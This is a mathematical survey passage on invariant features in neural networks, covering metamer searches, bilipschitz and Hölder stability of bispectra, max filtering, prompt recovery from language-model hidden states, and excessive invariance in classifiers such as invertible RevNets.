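The softmax, the last step of a classifier, turns one score per class into probabilities. Sanborn and colleagues therefore compared the 32,896 outputs of their network with the ten scores of the other two. Ten scores cannot separate all images of 256 pixels, so metamers at that layer are unavoidable, whatever pooling comes before it. A Bispectral Neural Network with a classifier attached would also end in ten scores and have metamers there. The experiment shows that the bispectral layer preserves much more than the final scores of E2CNN and Augerino, but it can't show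 how much of the difference is due to max pooling.

Sanborn and Miolane's comparison is fairer because they examine both networks just before the classifier and change little except the pooling. Collisions were also certain to exist in their max pooling network, since it reduces 256 pixels to 24 numbers. The search also shows that colliding images are easy to find from random noise and can look nothing like a digit.

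Mataigne and colleagues tested the selective bispectrum on signals instead of images. For each of three signals on the cyclic group of order 30, they used gradient descent to minimise the squared distance between selective bispectra, divided by 30. An Armijo line search shortened each step until the loss fell by a sufficient amount, and they stopped when the loss was below 10⁻⁴. All three searches ended at shifted copies of the original signals. The full bispectra also matched, although the searches had used only the selected entries.

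Completeness on cyclic groups was already a theorem, so no search could have found an exact collision if the three signals had no zero Fourier coefficients. The experiment tested whether gradient descent can reach the orbit in practice.

### Directions with zero gradient

A search can recover the target only if the features respond to every change in the image. Suppose an image has two pixels and the network's only filter adds them. The target (3,0) gives a response of 3. Starting from (1,−1), gradient descent always changes both pixels by the same amount, so it stops at (2.5, 0.5). The difference between the pixels stays at 2 because the gradient in that direction is zero.

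The same thing should happen in Sanborn and Miolane's network for eight rotations, whose filters do not respond to at least 64 of the 256 directions in which an image can vary. Every gradient is a weighted sum of the filters and their rotated copies, so plain gradient descent leaves the noise in those directions unchanged. If the starting pixels have a standard deviation of 1, the remaining noise has a standard deviation of about 0.5 per pixel, which would be easy to see on images whose pixels range from 0 to 1. Adam can change this noise because it rescales the gradient pixel by pixel, but the loss contains no information about where the target lies in those directions.

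Yet Sanborn and Miolane report that the optimised images are identical to the targets up to the group action. They do not state the optimiser or the strength of the initial noise for this experiment. The search may have used their other digit network, which also covers reflections and whose feature maps contain more values than the image has pixels. Very faint initial noise, or a penalty that shrinks unused pixel values, could also explain the clean images if the digits themselves have little content in the directions the network ignores.

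The result can't show that the eight-rotation network is complete on images, because adding an ignored pattern to a digit produces a collision without any search.

The Bispectral Neural Network has a square weight matrix, so its first layer need not ignore any input direction. But its training images were black outside a circle, so about 50 of the 256 pixels were always black and the training data had no patterns in the corners. If the optimised images matched their targets in the corners too, the features must still respond to those pixels.

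Mataigne and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the 30 values of the signal directly, without any filters.

### Local minima without collisions

For a complete invariant, the loss is zero only on the target's orbit, but the gradient can be zero elsewhere. A search that starts from (1,1,1,1) is a simple example. Shifting y doesn't change the loss, so all four entries of the gradient are equal at a constant signal, and y is still a constant signal after every step. Starting from random noise avoids this problem.

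A random start can still lead to a false local minimum, a point where the loss is above zero but every small change increases it. Take the target

(19, 10, 10, 13, 10, 10).

Its Fourier coefficients are 72, 6, 12, 6, 12 and 6. None is zero, so its bispectrum determines it up to a shift. But the squared distance to its full bispectrum has a local minimum near

(17.0, 11.9, 8.1, 15.0, 8.1, 11.9),

which is about 4.8 away from the nearest shift of the target. The two signals differ mainly in the sign of the alternating pattern (1,−1,1,−1,1,−1). To correct the sign, the search would first have to shrink the pattern to zero. That makes the bispectral entries that record its strength worse, by more than the other entries improve, so gradient descent stays where it is.

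The distance between the two bispectra is only 0.8% of the size of the target's bispectrum, mostly because the entry B(0,0) = 72³ is so large and matches almost exactly. This signal would therefore count as a metamer at a tolerance of 1%. A much stricter tolerance would correctly rule it out, but the search would still not have recovered the target.

*Likelihood landscape and maximum likelihood estimation for the discrete orbit recovery model* (2020) studies these minima in the related problem of recovering a signal from very noisy, randomly shifted copies. It proves that signals with up to five entries have none, but that some signals of each longer length do. For even lengths, the minima correspond to known local minima of an objective for recovering signals from their bispectra. The paper also finds a new family for odd lengths.

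A better optimisation method can help. Bendory and colleagues search only for the phases of the Fourier coefficients, with a trust-region method that uses both the slope and the curvature of the loss. In tests without noise, the method recovered the signal from random starts, with a minor exception for real signals of even length.

An explicit inversion formula, such as the one Lantow and Miolane derived for images on a disk, needs no search. It applies to every image that meets its conditions, whereas a search examines one target at a time. Lantow and Miolane checked their formula by converting pictures of digits, clothing and cells to their invariants and back.

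### Recovering signals on a sphere

The selection of spherical invariants that Mathe and colleagues introduced in 2026 has no closed formula for its inverse and no proof of completeness, so a search can provide new evidence. Their search used 32 targets, made up of 16 random signals and eight handwritten digits projected onto the sphere in two orientations each. Each target had 256 unknown coefficients, which the search had to recover from 380 invariants.

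One of the two methods they tried was gradient descent on the image, starting from noise, with four restarts and 8,000 Adam steps. They rotated each result to align it as closely as possible with the target, then measured the remaining error.

The other was a solver that works on the coefficients one degree at a time:

1. It starts from random values and fits all coefficients of degrees 0 to 4 together. It uses the Levenberg–Marquardt method, which repeatedly replaces the equations with linear approximations and solves those.
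2. It adds the coefficients of the next degree and fits all degrees again, including the earlier ones.
3. It repeats this up to degree 15, keeping as many as 12 candidate solutions along the way.

| Outcome | Digits (16) | Random signals (16) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent matched the invariants to within 1% | 14 | 0 |
| Gradient descent recovered the image | 9 | 0 |
| The degree-by-degree solver recovered the image | 16 | 16 |

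For gradient descent, an image counted as recovered if its relative error after alignment was at most 0.3, which is lenient. The solver's errors were between 0.0014 and 0.0070, and its invariants matched to better than 10⁻¹³. Almost all of the image error came from the alignment, which rotates a picture by interpolating between grid points. Mathe and colleagues measured errors of about the same size when they rotated the targets exactly and aligned them back in the same way.

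On the random signals, gradient descent stalled with a median error of 7.5% in the invariants. This method alone found no exact collisions, but it also failed to recover any of the random signals. The solver later recovered all of them from the same invariants, so the failure to recover them was due to the optimiser.

A loose tolerance can also produce false collisions. Gradient descent matched the invariants of 14 digits to within 1% but recovered only nine of the images, so at least five results had nearly the right invariants and the wrong image. With a tolerance of 1%, these would look like metamers, but the solver found no exact collision for the same targets. The five could be near-collisions, false local minima, or points where gradient descent was still making slow progress.

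The solver's results also depended on whether it refitted the lower degrees when adding new ones. When it kept them fixed, small errors accumulated until the mismatch rose just above the acceptance threshold of 10⁻¹⁰, and the solver failed on a digit 1 at degree 15 and a digit 0 at degree 10. When it refitted every degree each time, it succeeded on both.

### How much a failed search proves

A search that finds no metamers is informative only if it also matches the target's features. If the loss stays high, the search has found no image with those features, so it gives little evidence about whether a metamer exists. Reports should include the final feature distances and the share of runs that reached the tolerance. Sanborn and Miolane report that all 100 searches reached the target's orbit, which is much stronger evidence against metamers than a report that 100 searches failed to find one.

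Recovering a target does not rule out a second orbit with the same invariants. If every spherical target had one, and each run were equally likely to end in either orbit, the chance of recovering the target's orbit 32 times in a row would be about 1 in 4 billion. But the runs could easily miss a second orbit that only a few starting points lead to.

Mathe and colleagues also tested for collisions with a method that doesn't depend on a search's starting point. For random signals, they computed how the invariants of each degree change when the coefficients of that degree change. From degree 4 to degree 100, the invariants responded independently to every coefficient. With the lower degrees fixed, this rules out continuous families of collisions near a typical signal, such as the decoy shapes that Shaska and Beshaj constructed for other descriptors. It does not rule out a separate solution far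 away, and excluding the mirror image requires another method.

The choice of targets limits what all these experiments can show. Even if a search never missed a collision, finding none for 100 random digits would show only that at most about 3% of such digits have collisions, at 95% confidence. Random signals also almost never include the exceptional cases, such as (2,1,0,1), that an adversary can choose. A harder test would optimise both images to increase their orbit distance while keeping their features equal.

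All these searches look for invariance-based adversarial examples. Mataigne and colleagues tested the selective bispectrum against this kind of example when they called it robust to adversarial attacks. None of the searches measures how far a small change to an image can move its features. Multiplying every feature by 1,000, for example, would not change which images collide exactly, but it would make the features 1,000 times more sensitive to any change in the image.

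## Near-collisions and the stability of complete invariants

A feature distance means little on its own, because it depends on how the features are scaled. It becomes informative when we compare it with the orbit distance d. An invariant f is bilipschitz if there are constants a > 0 and b < ∞ such that

a · d(x, y) ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ b · d(x, y) for all x and y.

The largest possible a is the lower Lipschitz bound, the smallest possible b is the upper Lipschitz bound, and b/a is the distortion. Rescaling the features changes a and b by the same factor, so the distortion stays the same.

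A lower bound a > 0 on the ratio of feature distance to orbit distance rules out near-collisions, because feature vectors within δ of each other must come from orbits within δ/a of each other. An upper bound on this ratio limits how far a small change to the input can move the features. The largest entry of a signal, for example, has the upper bound 1 but no positive lower bound, because different orbits can share the same maximum. A complete invariant has no such collisions, but it may still lack a positive lower bound, since the ratio can be positive for every pair of distinct orbits and still come arbitrarily close to zero.

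*Towards a bilipschitz invariant theory* (Cahill, Iverson and Mixon, 2023) shows how distortion affects a search for similar items. Suppose a program stores the features of many items and returns the item whose features are closest to those of a query. With a distortion of 3, the returned item's orbit distance from the query is at most three times that of the true nearest item. Without a lower bound, this guarantee is lost, and the program may return an item quite different from the query.

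### A pair the bispectrum barely separates

The signals m + cos(πj/2 + φ) with φ = 0 and φ = π/4 have identical bispectra because their Fourier coefficient X(2) is zero. Adding a faint alternating pattern, ε(−1)^j, to both signals removes the zero. With m = 1 they become

(2 + ε, 1 − ε, ε, 1 − ε) and about (1.71 + ε, 0.29 − ε, 0.29 + ε, 1.71 − ε).

The Fourier coefficients are now

X(0) = 4, X(1) = 2e^(iφ), X(2) = 4ε, X(3) = 2e^(−iφ).

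None of them is zero, so Kakarala's theorem applies and the bispectra must differ. The sixteen entries are:

- B(0,0) = 64, and six entries equal to 16, which do not involve X(2).
- Three entries equal to 64ε², which contain X(2) twice.
- B(1,1), B(1,2) and B(2,1), which equal 16εe^(2iφ).
- B(3,3), B(2,3) and B(3,2), which equal 16εe^(−2iφ).

Only the last six depend on φ. For φ = 0 they all equal 16ε. For φ = π/4 three of them equal 16εi and the other three −16εi. Each of the six therefore differs by 16√2·ε, and the distance between the two bispectra is

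√6 · 16√2 · ε = 32√3 · ε ≈ 55.4ε.

The orbit distance is still √8·sin(π/8) ≈ 1.08. This is the distance without a shift, because the alternating pattern cancels when we subtract one signal from the other. A shift by two places preserves the pattern but increases the angle between the two waves. A shift by one or three places never makes the angle smaller than π/4, and it reverses the pattern's sign, which adds 16ε² to the squared distance.

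At ε = 0.001, the bispectra are about 0.055 apart, less than a tenth of a percent of their length of 75. The signals have a length of about 2.45 and are 1.08 apart. The ratio of feature distance to orbit distance is about 51ε, so it falls below any proposed positive lower bound when ε is small enough. The same happens for any other non-zero mean m.

A classifier that receives the bispectrum can still separate this pair, but it must be very sensitive to small changes in its input. Changing its output by 1 between the two feature vectors requires a slope of at least 18 when ε is 0.001 and at least 18,000 when ε is 0.000001.

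Near an exact collision, any classifier must either confuse two very different inputs or change its answer after a tiny perturbation. Removing the alternating pattern from both signals makes their bispectra identical, so the classifier gives them the same answer. If it gave the original signals different answers, its answer must have changed for at least one of them, even though removing the pattern moves a signal by only 2ε, or 0.002 in the example.

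### Why smooth invariants have no lower bound

The ε pair is hard to separate because there is an exact collision nearby. Smooth invariants have a further weakness, which remains even if they separate every orbit. Consider the signals

(1 + t, 0, 1 − t, 0)

for small t. Shifting by two places turns t into −t, so every shift-invariant function has the same value at t and −t. If the function is also differentiable, its slope at t = 0 must be zero. The orbit distance from (1,0,1,0), however, grows in proportion to t, as √2·|t|.

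For the bispectrum, twelve entries change from 0 to 8t², so the feature distance is about 27.7t². Dividing t by 10 divides the orbit distance by 10 and the feature distance by 100. At t = 0.01, the orbit distance is 0.014 and the feature distance is 0.0028. At t = 0.001, the orbit distance is 0.0014 and the feature distance is 0.000028.

Cahill and colleagues proved in 2023 that this happens for every finite group. Suppose some member g other than the identity leaves the signal x unchanged. Then an invariant that is differentiable at x has no lower Lipschitz bound. The idea of the proof is as follows:

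1. Choose a direction v perpendicular to every signal that g leaves unchanged.
2. Since g fixes x and f is invariant, f(x + tv) = f(x + t·gv). The slope of f at x is therefore the same in the directions v, gv, g²v and so on.
3. The average of these directions is unchanged by g, but it is also perpendicular to everything that g leaves unchanged, so it is zero.
4. The derivative is linear, so its value on the average is the average of those equal slopes. The slope along v is therefore zero.
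5. The other members of the orbit of x are some fixed distance away, so for small t the orbit distance from x to x + tv is simply t times the length of v. The features change by an amount that shrinks faster than t.

Every group leaves the zero signal unchanged, so no invariant that is differentiable at zero can be bilipschitz on the whole space, unless the group contains only the identity. Excluding zero does not solve this for shifts, because shifts also leave every constant signal unchanged.

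They applied the theorem to multi-reference alignment, the problem of recovering a signal from many noisy, shifted copies. One approach is to estimate the bispectrum from the copies and then convert the estimate back to a signal. Earlier work had shown that the conversion is locally Lipschitz where no Fourier coefficient is zero, so near any such signal it magnifies errors by at most some factor that may depend on the signal. If a single factor β worked for all these signals, the bispectrum would have the lower bound 1/β on them. These signals come arbitrarily close to every other signal, so by continuity the bound would hold everywhere. This contradicts the theorem, because the bispectrum is differentiable at constant signals. The conversion can therefore magnify errors in the estimated bispectrum by arbitrarily large factors.

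The inputs in this proof's pairs also move closer together, so the pairs are not near-collisions in the usual sense. The features lose detail near symmetric inputs. If a picture is unchanged by a half turn and someone adds a faint mark on one side, the broken symmetry barely affects the features, because its effect is proportional to the square of the mark's strength.

For infinite groups, the condition must be stated more carefully. In three-dimensional space, for example, every rotation about a vector leaves that vector unchanged. Yet the vector's length is a complete invariant under rotations, it is differentiable except at zero, and differences in length equal the orbit distances. Qaddura (2024), in *A max filtering local stability theorem with application to weighted phase retrieval*, proved that for compact groups the theorem holds at every point with more symmetry than a typical point.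 In the rotation example, the only such point is the zero vector, where length is not differentiable.

### Hölder bounds

A smooth invariant that separates all orbits can still satisfy a weaker inequality, called a Hölder bound:

d(x, y) ≤ C · ‖f(x) − f(y)‖^α, with 0 < α ≤ 1.

With α = 1 this is a lower Lipschitz bound. A smaller α allows a larger orbit distance for the same small difference in features. In *Chirality of Spherical Harmonics and Automorphisms of Hyperelliptic Curves*, Shaska (2026) proved that polynomial invariants separating all orbits satisfy such a bound on a bounded set of inputs. The proof uses the Łojasiewicz inequality, which limits how flat one function of this kind can be near the points where another is zero.

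He also calculated how small α must be for a simple description of a three-dimensional shape. The description consists of a number, a vector and a symmetric 3 by 3 matrix whose diagonal entries add up to zero. Seven polynomials determine it up to rotation. The constant C is ignored in the last column of the table.

| Shape | Exponent α | Orbit distance that a feature difference of 10⁻⁶ allows |
|---|---|---|
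| No rotational symmetry, matrix with three different eigenvalues | 1 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Arrow along one axis of the matrix | at most 1/2 | at least 10⁻³ |
| Arrow of length zero | at most 1/3 | at least 10⁻² |
| All coefficients near zero | at most 1/6 | at least 10⁻¹ |

The 1/6 comes from mirror images. Six of the seven polynomials have the same value for a shape and its reflection, and only the seventh, which has degree six, differs. Shrinking both shapes by a factor t multiplies their orbit distance by t and the difference in that polynomial by t⁶.

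Shaska's theorem does not apply to the bispectrum of cyclic signals, because the bispectrum does not separate all orbits. In the ε example, the orbit distance stays at 1.08 while the feature distance goes to zero, so no choice of C and α gives a Hölder bound. Any such bound would require higher-order invariants as well.

### Cubic scaling

The bispectrum also lacks an upper Lipschitz bound, because multiplying a signal by c multiplies its bispectrum by c³. Changing (0,0,0,0) to (3,1,0,0) moves the signal by 3.16 and its bispectrum by about 130. Changing (150,50,0,0) to (153,51,0,0) moves the signal by the same distance, but it moves the bispectrum by (51³ − 50³) × 130, which is about 990,000.

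Cahill and colleagues showed that all polynomial invariants have this difficulty. If the group has more than one member, no polynomial invariant has a lower Lipschitz bound. A polynomial invariant has an upper bound only if it is a linear function plus a constant, and then it is not complete. For images, an upper bound exists because pixel values are limited, but it may be very large.

One remedy is to apply the invariant to a signal of length 1 and multiply the result by the original length:

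Φ(x) = ‖x‖ · F(x/‖x‖).

For the bispectrum, this amounts to dividing by ‖x‖². Doubling the signal now doubles the features. Cahill, Contreras and Contreras Hip (2019), in *Complete Set of Translation Invariant Measurements with Lipschitz Bounds*, proved that this construction has an upper Lipschitz bound for any smooth F, but that their own polynomial invariants for cyclic groups still have no lower Lipschitz bound under it. In their example, two signals of norm 1 are about ε apart, and their features differ by an amount of order ε².

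The same is true of the ε pair. Both signals have squared length 6 + 4ε², so normalisation divides both bispectra by the same number. The distance between the bispectra falls from about 55ε to 9.2ε, while the orbit distance remains 1.08.

Normalisation repairs both Lipschitz bounds for some groups. If the only symmetry is a change of sign, so that x and −x are equivalent, the products of all pairs of entries of x form a complete invariant. After division by ‖x‖, its lower and upper Lipschitz bounds are 1 and √2. Cahill and colleagues proved that a finite group has a polynomial invariant that is bilipschitz on signals of norm 1 if and only if no group element except the identity leaves any non-zero signal unchanged. Shifts fail this condition because they leave constant signals unchanged.

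The Bispectral Neural Network divides the features by their own length, which places very faint signals as far apart in feature space as bright ones. For (3,1,0,0) and its mirror image (3,0,0,1), the feature distance is about 0.45. Dividing both signals by 1,000 reduces their orbit distance to 0.0014 but leaves the feature distance at 0.45. Near zero, therefore, no constant multiple of the orbit distance bounds the feature distance from above.

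Another option is to replace the size of each Fourier coefficient with its cube root before computing the bispectrum. This also makes the features scale in proportion to the signal, but Qaddura points out that the resulting map has no upper Lipschitz bound. The cube root is infinitely steep at zero, so a coefficient of 0.000001 becomes 0.01. In the ε example with ε = 0.001, the cube root increases the feature distance between the two signals from 0.055 to 0.87. But adding the alternating pattern to either signal, a change of only 0.002, now moves its features by 0.62.

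The function sign(x) log(1 + |x|), which Mathe and colleagues recommend for bispectral values, shrinks large values but leaves small ones almost unchanged. The six entries that separate the ε pair are small, so at ε = 0.001 the distance remains 0.055. Because the large entries shrink, the difference rises from 0.07% to about 0.7% of the length of the feature vector. This may help a classifier whose sensitivity is set by the largest features.

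The logarithm introduces new near-collisions among bright signals. The orbit distance between 1,000 × (3,1,0,0) and 1,001 × (3,1,0,0) is 3.16, but after the logarithm their features are about 0.014 apart. There is also no upper bound, valid for all signals, on how much the features can change relative to the orbit distance. If every entry of a signal is 10,000, adding a wave of height 0.01 raises some bispectral entries from 0 to 16, and the corresponding features after the logarithm from 0 to 2.8.

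None of these adjustments can remove the near-collisions around an exact collision. At ε = 0 the two signals have the same bispectrum, so any continuous function of it gives them the same value, and the two values must stay close for small ε.

### Max filtering

To be bilipschitz, an invariant has to have kinks at symmetric inputs. Max filtering, introduced in *Group-invariant max filtering* (2022), provides them by taking a maximum. For a fixed signal z, called a template, the max filter is

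M_z(x) = the maximum, over all members g of the group, of ⟨x, g z⟩,

where ⟨x, g z⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. For shifts, this means sliding the template along the signal and keeping the best match. With the template (1,0,0,0), the result is simply the largest entry.

The template (3,2,1,0) separates the three signals that max pooling confuses. Its four shifts are (3,2,1,0), (0,3,2,1), (1,0,3,2) and (2,1,0,3), and their products with each signal are:

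| Signal | Products with the four shifts | Max filter |
|---|---|---|
| (3,1,0,0) | 11, 3, 3, 7 | 11 |
| (3,0,1,0) | 10, 2, 6, 6 | 10 |
| (3,0,0,1) | 9, 1, 5, 9 | 9 |

A max filter measures how far a signal's orbit is from the template's orbit, because

d(x, z)² = ‖x‖² + ‖z‖² − 2M_z(x).

Several templates therefore locate an orbit by its distances from known landmarks. Each max filter also has an upper Lipschitz bound equal to the norm of its template.

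Two templates are enough to separate the ε pair. The template (1,0,0,0) gives the largest entry, which is 2 + ε for the first signal and about 1.71 + ε for the second. The template (1,1,0,0) gives the largest sum of two neighbours, which is 3 for the first and about 3.41 for the second. The distance between the two feature pairs is 0.51 for every small ε, including zero. The table compares this distance with the smooth alternatives. The orbit distance is 1.08 throughout.

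| ε | Bispectrum | Divided by ‖x‖² | Cube roots | Logarithm | Two max filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 0.92 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 0.51 |
| 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.092 | 1.9 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0.001 | 0.055 | 0.0092 | 0.87 | 0.055 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |

These two templates do not separate all orbits. Later work has reduced the number needed for a guarantee. For a finite group of m members acting on signals with d entries, the original paper proved that on the order of m²d random templates, up to logarithmic factors, give a bilipschitz invariant. *Injectivity, stability, and positive definiteness of max filtering* (2022) lowered this to χ(d − 1) + 1 generic templates, where χ depends on the group and is at most m. Cahill and colleagues state in their 2026 paper on approximation theorems that 2d generic templates are enough. For the four shifts of a four-entry signal, 13 templates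 are enough by the 2022 result and 8 by the 2026 result.

A network that compares an image with a filter in every orientation and keeps the maximum computes a max filter with that filter as the template. The max pooling network that Sanborn and Miolane tested had 24 filters for images of 256 pixels, far too few for a complete invariant. For quarter turns, 512 generic filters would make the same operation complete and bilipschitz, if the network does not apply a ReLU before pooling.

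### Coorbits and piecewise linear invariants

A max filter keeps only the largest inner product between a signal and the shifted copies of a template. A coorbit embedding sorts all of these inner products and may keep several. With the template (3,2,1,0), the sorted lists are 11, 7, 3, 3 for the first signal in the table, 10, 6, 6, 2 for the second and 9, 9, 5, 1 for the third. One can, for example, keep the first and third numbers of each list and add more templates until the invariant separates all orbits.

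Max filters, coorbit embeddings, and invariant ReLU networks without bias terms are all continuous and piecewise linear, and doubling the signal doubles their output. Tsoukanis (2026) shows in *Distortion of Random Max Filters over Reflection Groups* that, for a finite group, any invariant with these properties that separates all orbits is bilipschitz.

His proof relies on a lemma by Sverdlov and colleagues, which works as follows. If we measure distances by adding absolute differences, both the feature distance and the orbit distance are piecewise linear functions of the pair (x, y). We can divide all pairs with entries between −1 and 1 into finitely many polytopes on which both functions are linear up to a constant. On each polytope, the values at the corners determine all the others. Completeness means that the feature distance is zero at a corner only if the orbit distance is zero there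 too. At the remaining corners, the ratio of feature distance to orbit distance is positive, and since there are finitely many corners, it has a positive minimum. This minimum is a lower bound for the ratio on the whole polytope, and rescaling extends the bound to all signals. The argument doesn't apply to the bispectrum because the bispectrum is polynomial, and polynomials can flatten out between the corners.

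The proof does not give the size of the lower bound, which may be tiny. For groups generated by reflections, Tsoukanis calculated the limit that the distortion approaches as the number of random templates grows. If the group can change the sign of each of d entries independently, the limit is √(1 + 2d/(π − 2)), or about 21 for 256 entries. If the group can put the entries in any order, the limit grows like d^(3/2) and is proved to be at most about 3,300 for 256 entries. For the symmetries of a regular polygon with k sides, acting on the plane, the limit is about 1.1k. Adding more random templates does not improve on these limits.

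A linear layer after the max filters can greatly reduce their distortion. Cahill and colleagues illustrate this in their 2026 paper with three-entry signals whose entries the group can reorder freely. The templates (1,0,0), (1,1,0) and (1,1,1) give the largest entry, the sum of the two largest and the sum of all three. For (5,2,9), these are 9, 14 and 16. Keeping the first value and subtracting each value from the next gives 9, 5 and 2, which is the signal in descending order. This linear step lowers the distortion from about 4.05 to exactly 1.

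They proved that some combination of max filters and a linear layer comes arbitrarily close to the lowest possible distortion in three cases: groups generated by reflections, rotations of the plane by multiples of a fixed angle, and a change of sign. For the change of sign, the lowest possible distortion is √2 (about 1.41), while max filters alone cannot do better than 1.66. The proof does not cover cyclic shifts of three or more entries, but numerical tests suggest that the result may hold more widely.

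Computing a max filter means comparing the signal with the template in every position. With N possible shifts, a fast Fourier transform computes all the inner products for one template in about N log N operations, so 2N templates take about N² log N. The selective bispectrum takes about N log N operations in total and produces half as many numbers.

Max filtering compares better on images that can rotate by any angle. Qaddura considers a nearest-neighbour search in electron microscopy, which looks for images of a molecule from similar viewing angles. Earlier work used a bispectrum that has on the order of L⁵ numbers for an image of L by L pixels and is not bilipschitz. Qaddura separates out the part of the image that rotation leaves unchanged, and his theorem then guarantees a bilipschitz invariant from on the order of L³ templates. He expects max filters to be faster and more accurate, but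 did not test this on images. For most infinite groups, it is still unknown whether every complete set of max filters is bilipschitz.

*Quantitative Approximation Rates for Group Equivariant Learning* (2026) describes growing work on bilipschitz models, including models for rotations, and shows why they are useful as a first layer. If E is a bilipschitz invariant and the desired output is a function f of the input, the rest of the network has to learn f(E⁻¹(·)), which is f expressed in terms of the features. Because E⁻¹ magnifies distances by at most a factor of 1/a, this function has the same type of smoothness as f, so the known approximation rates for ordinary networks apply. If the first layer computes the bispectrum instead, the rest of the network may have to learn a much steeper function.

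Tsoukanis also mentions FSW-GNN, a graph network that its designers proved to be bilipschitz. A common alternative, which applies a ReLU to each member of a set and sums the results, has only a Hölder-type lower bound that holds on bounded sets, on average over random weights.

### What injectivity gives a language model

Kakarala's theorem on the bispectrum for shifts excludes some inputs, and an adversary can choose one of those. For language models, the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues excludes some weights instead. If a model's weights are outside this exceptional set, no two prompts within its context length collide.

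Training does not lead into this set because, except on a set of measure zero, a step of gradient descent cannot flatten a region of weight space that has volume into one that has none. The proof requires smooth activation functions, such as GELU, and does not cover quantised models. Someone who controls the weights can still create collisions on purpose, for instance by giving two words the same embedding.

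The theorem doesn't guarantee a margin of any particular size between the hidden states of different prompts. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the smallest distance between their hidden states is positive, but it could be arbitrarily small. The set of weights for which two given prompts have hidden states less than 10⁻⁶ apart may have positive measure. Nikolaou and colleagues used 10⁻⁶ as the threshold in their tests and found no pair below it, which is evidence of a margin for the prompts they sampled.

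For long prompts, a counting argument shows that the margin cannot hold everywhere. Take a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, whose final hidden state is a vector of 4,096 numbers with length at most 100. This space can hold at most about 10^34,000 points that are all at least 10⁻⁶ apart. There are more possible prompts of 7,300 tokens than that, so at least two of them must have hidden states closer than 10⁻⁶, even in exact arithmetic. The argument does not identify these prompts, and they may well be meaningless strings.

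A lower Lipschitz bound would also need a distance between prompts, which the theorem does not use. Two prompts may differ in a single token and have opposite meanings, or share no tokens and mean the same thing. Whether a small distance between hidden states is a harmful near-collision depends on what the prompts mean.

Nikolaou and colleagues also turned their result into an algorithm, SIPIT, which recovers a prompt from the hidden states at all its positions in one layer. It tries possible tokens for the first position until one produces the observed state, then repeats this for each later position. Each step only has to distinguish between possible next tokens after a known beginning. In their tests, the algorithm recovered prompts exactly. With noisy hidden states, it would need a tolerance larger than the noise but small enough to exclude the wrong tokens, so its success would depend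 on the margin.

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) describes language models as invertible only for restricted inputs. If an attacker can search over arbitrary inputs, not just real text, and only has to match the model's outputs approximately, the input they find need not resemble the original at all.

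## Excessive invariance in trained networks

Ordinary classifiers contain no complete invariant. Training determines which changes to the input they ignore, and some of these changes matter to people. The metamers of E2CNN and Augerino are examples from small digit-recognition networks. Similar collisions occur in large networks that process photographs and speech, and some defences against adversarial examples create more of these collisions.

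### Swapping the content behind the class scores

In 2018, Jacobsen and colleagues built a classifier whose collisions are easy to construct because almost all of it is invertible. The network, which they call a fully invertible RevNet, turns an image into an equally long list of numbers, and running it backwards recovers the image. One number per class serves as a score, and these scores form z_s. The classifier does not use the remaining numbers, z_n. For a 784-pixel image of a digit and ten classes, z_s has 10 numbers and z_n has 774.

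No two images collide until the classifier drops z_n. To produce a collision with an image A, one combines it with any other image B:

1. Run the network on A and keep the scores z_s.
2. Run it on B and keep the remaining variables z_n.
3. Put the two parts together and run the network backwards.

Combining the scores z_s of an image A with the remaining outputs z_n of an image B, and then inverting the network, gives an image with exactly the same scores as A. For example, suppose an image has two pixels, p and q, and the network computes z_s = p + q and z_n = p − q. If A is (3, 1) and B is (1, 4), the combination has z_s = 4 from A and z_n = −3 from B, which gives the image (0.5, 3.5). This image has the same score as A but looks much more like B.

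The same thing happened with real images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The combined image looked like B, but the classifier gave it exactly the same class probabilities as A. Most of the ImageNet results looked close to natural photographs, though some had coloured artefacts. The network was also reasonably accurate, with an error of 29.5% on ImageNet compared with 30.4% for the standard network ResNet18.

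Collisions at the class scores are unavoidable, and are harmless if the colliding images show the same kind of object. In this network, however, a clear picture of one kind of object collides with a clear picture of another kind.

Jacobsen and colleagues also attacked an ordinary, non-invertible network, ResNet152. They started from one photograph and used gradient descent to change it until its 1,000 scores approximately matched those of another. Again, the content could change completely while the scores stayed almost the same.

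High test accuracy does not rule out such collisions. In 2019, Jacobsen and colleagues illustrated this with two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, of radii 1 and 1.3. The task is to tell which sphere a point lies on. Their classifier measures the length of the first 490 coordinates and ignores the last ten, which typically account for 2% of a point's squared length. It is therefore right on nearly every random test point.

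On a typical point of the inner sphere, the last ten coordinates have a combined length of about 0.14. Stretching them to 0.84 moves the point to the outer sphere, but the classifier still classifies it as "inner" because the other 490 coordinates have not changed. Points on the outer sphere have the opposite weakness, since shrinking their first 490 coordinates and stretching the last ten can change the classification to "inner" while keeping them on the outer sphere. Testing only for perturbation-based examples would therefore make the classifier seem safe on the inner sphere.

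### Why ordinary training permits it

Classifiers are usually trained to minimize the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The loss is close to zero whenever p is close to 1, whatever evidence the network used. Jacobsen and colleagues identify this as a major reason for excessive invariance. Suppose each training image shows a digit, and a single white pixel at the edge reveals its class. A network that uses only this pixel reaches a loss near zero, and also using the digit's shape would barely lower the loss further.

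Mutual information, written I(y; z), makes the argument precise. It measures how much knowing z reduces uncertainty about the label y. With ten equally common classes, it is at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Cross-entropy training increases I(y; z_s), and the white pixel alone can bring it to this maximum. The whole shape of the digit may then end up in z_n, which the classifier ignores.

Even without a planted pixel, z_n contained information about which digit was shown. A separate classifier given only z_n had a test error of 0.34% on ordinary MNIST digits, slightly lower than the 0.39% error from the class scores.

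Their remedy, the independence cross-entropy loss, penalises class information in z_n. A second classifier tries to predict the label from z_n while the main network learns to make it fail. If p_s is the probability that the scores give to the correct class and p_n is the probability from the second classifier, the two compete over

−log p_s + log p_n.

The main network minimises this expression and the second classifier maximises it. A further term encourages z_n to be independent of the scores.

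The justification starts from the fact that an invertible network loses no information, so

I(y; x) = I(y; z_n) + I(y; z_s | z_n),

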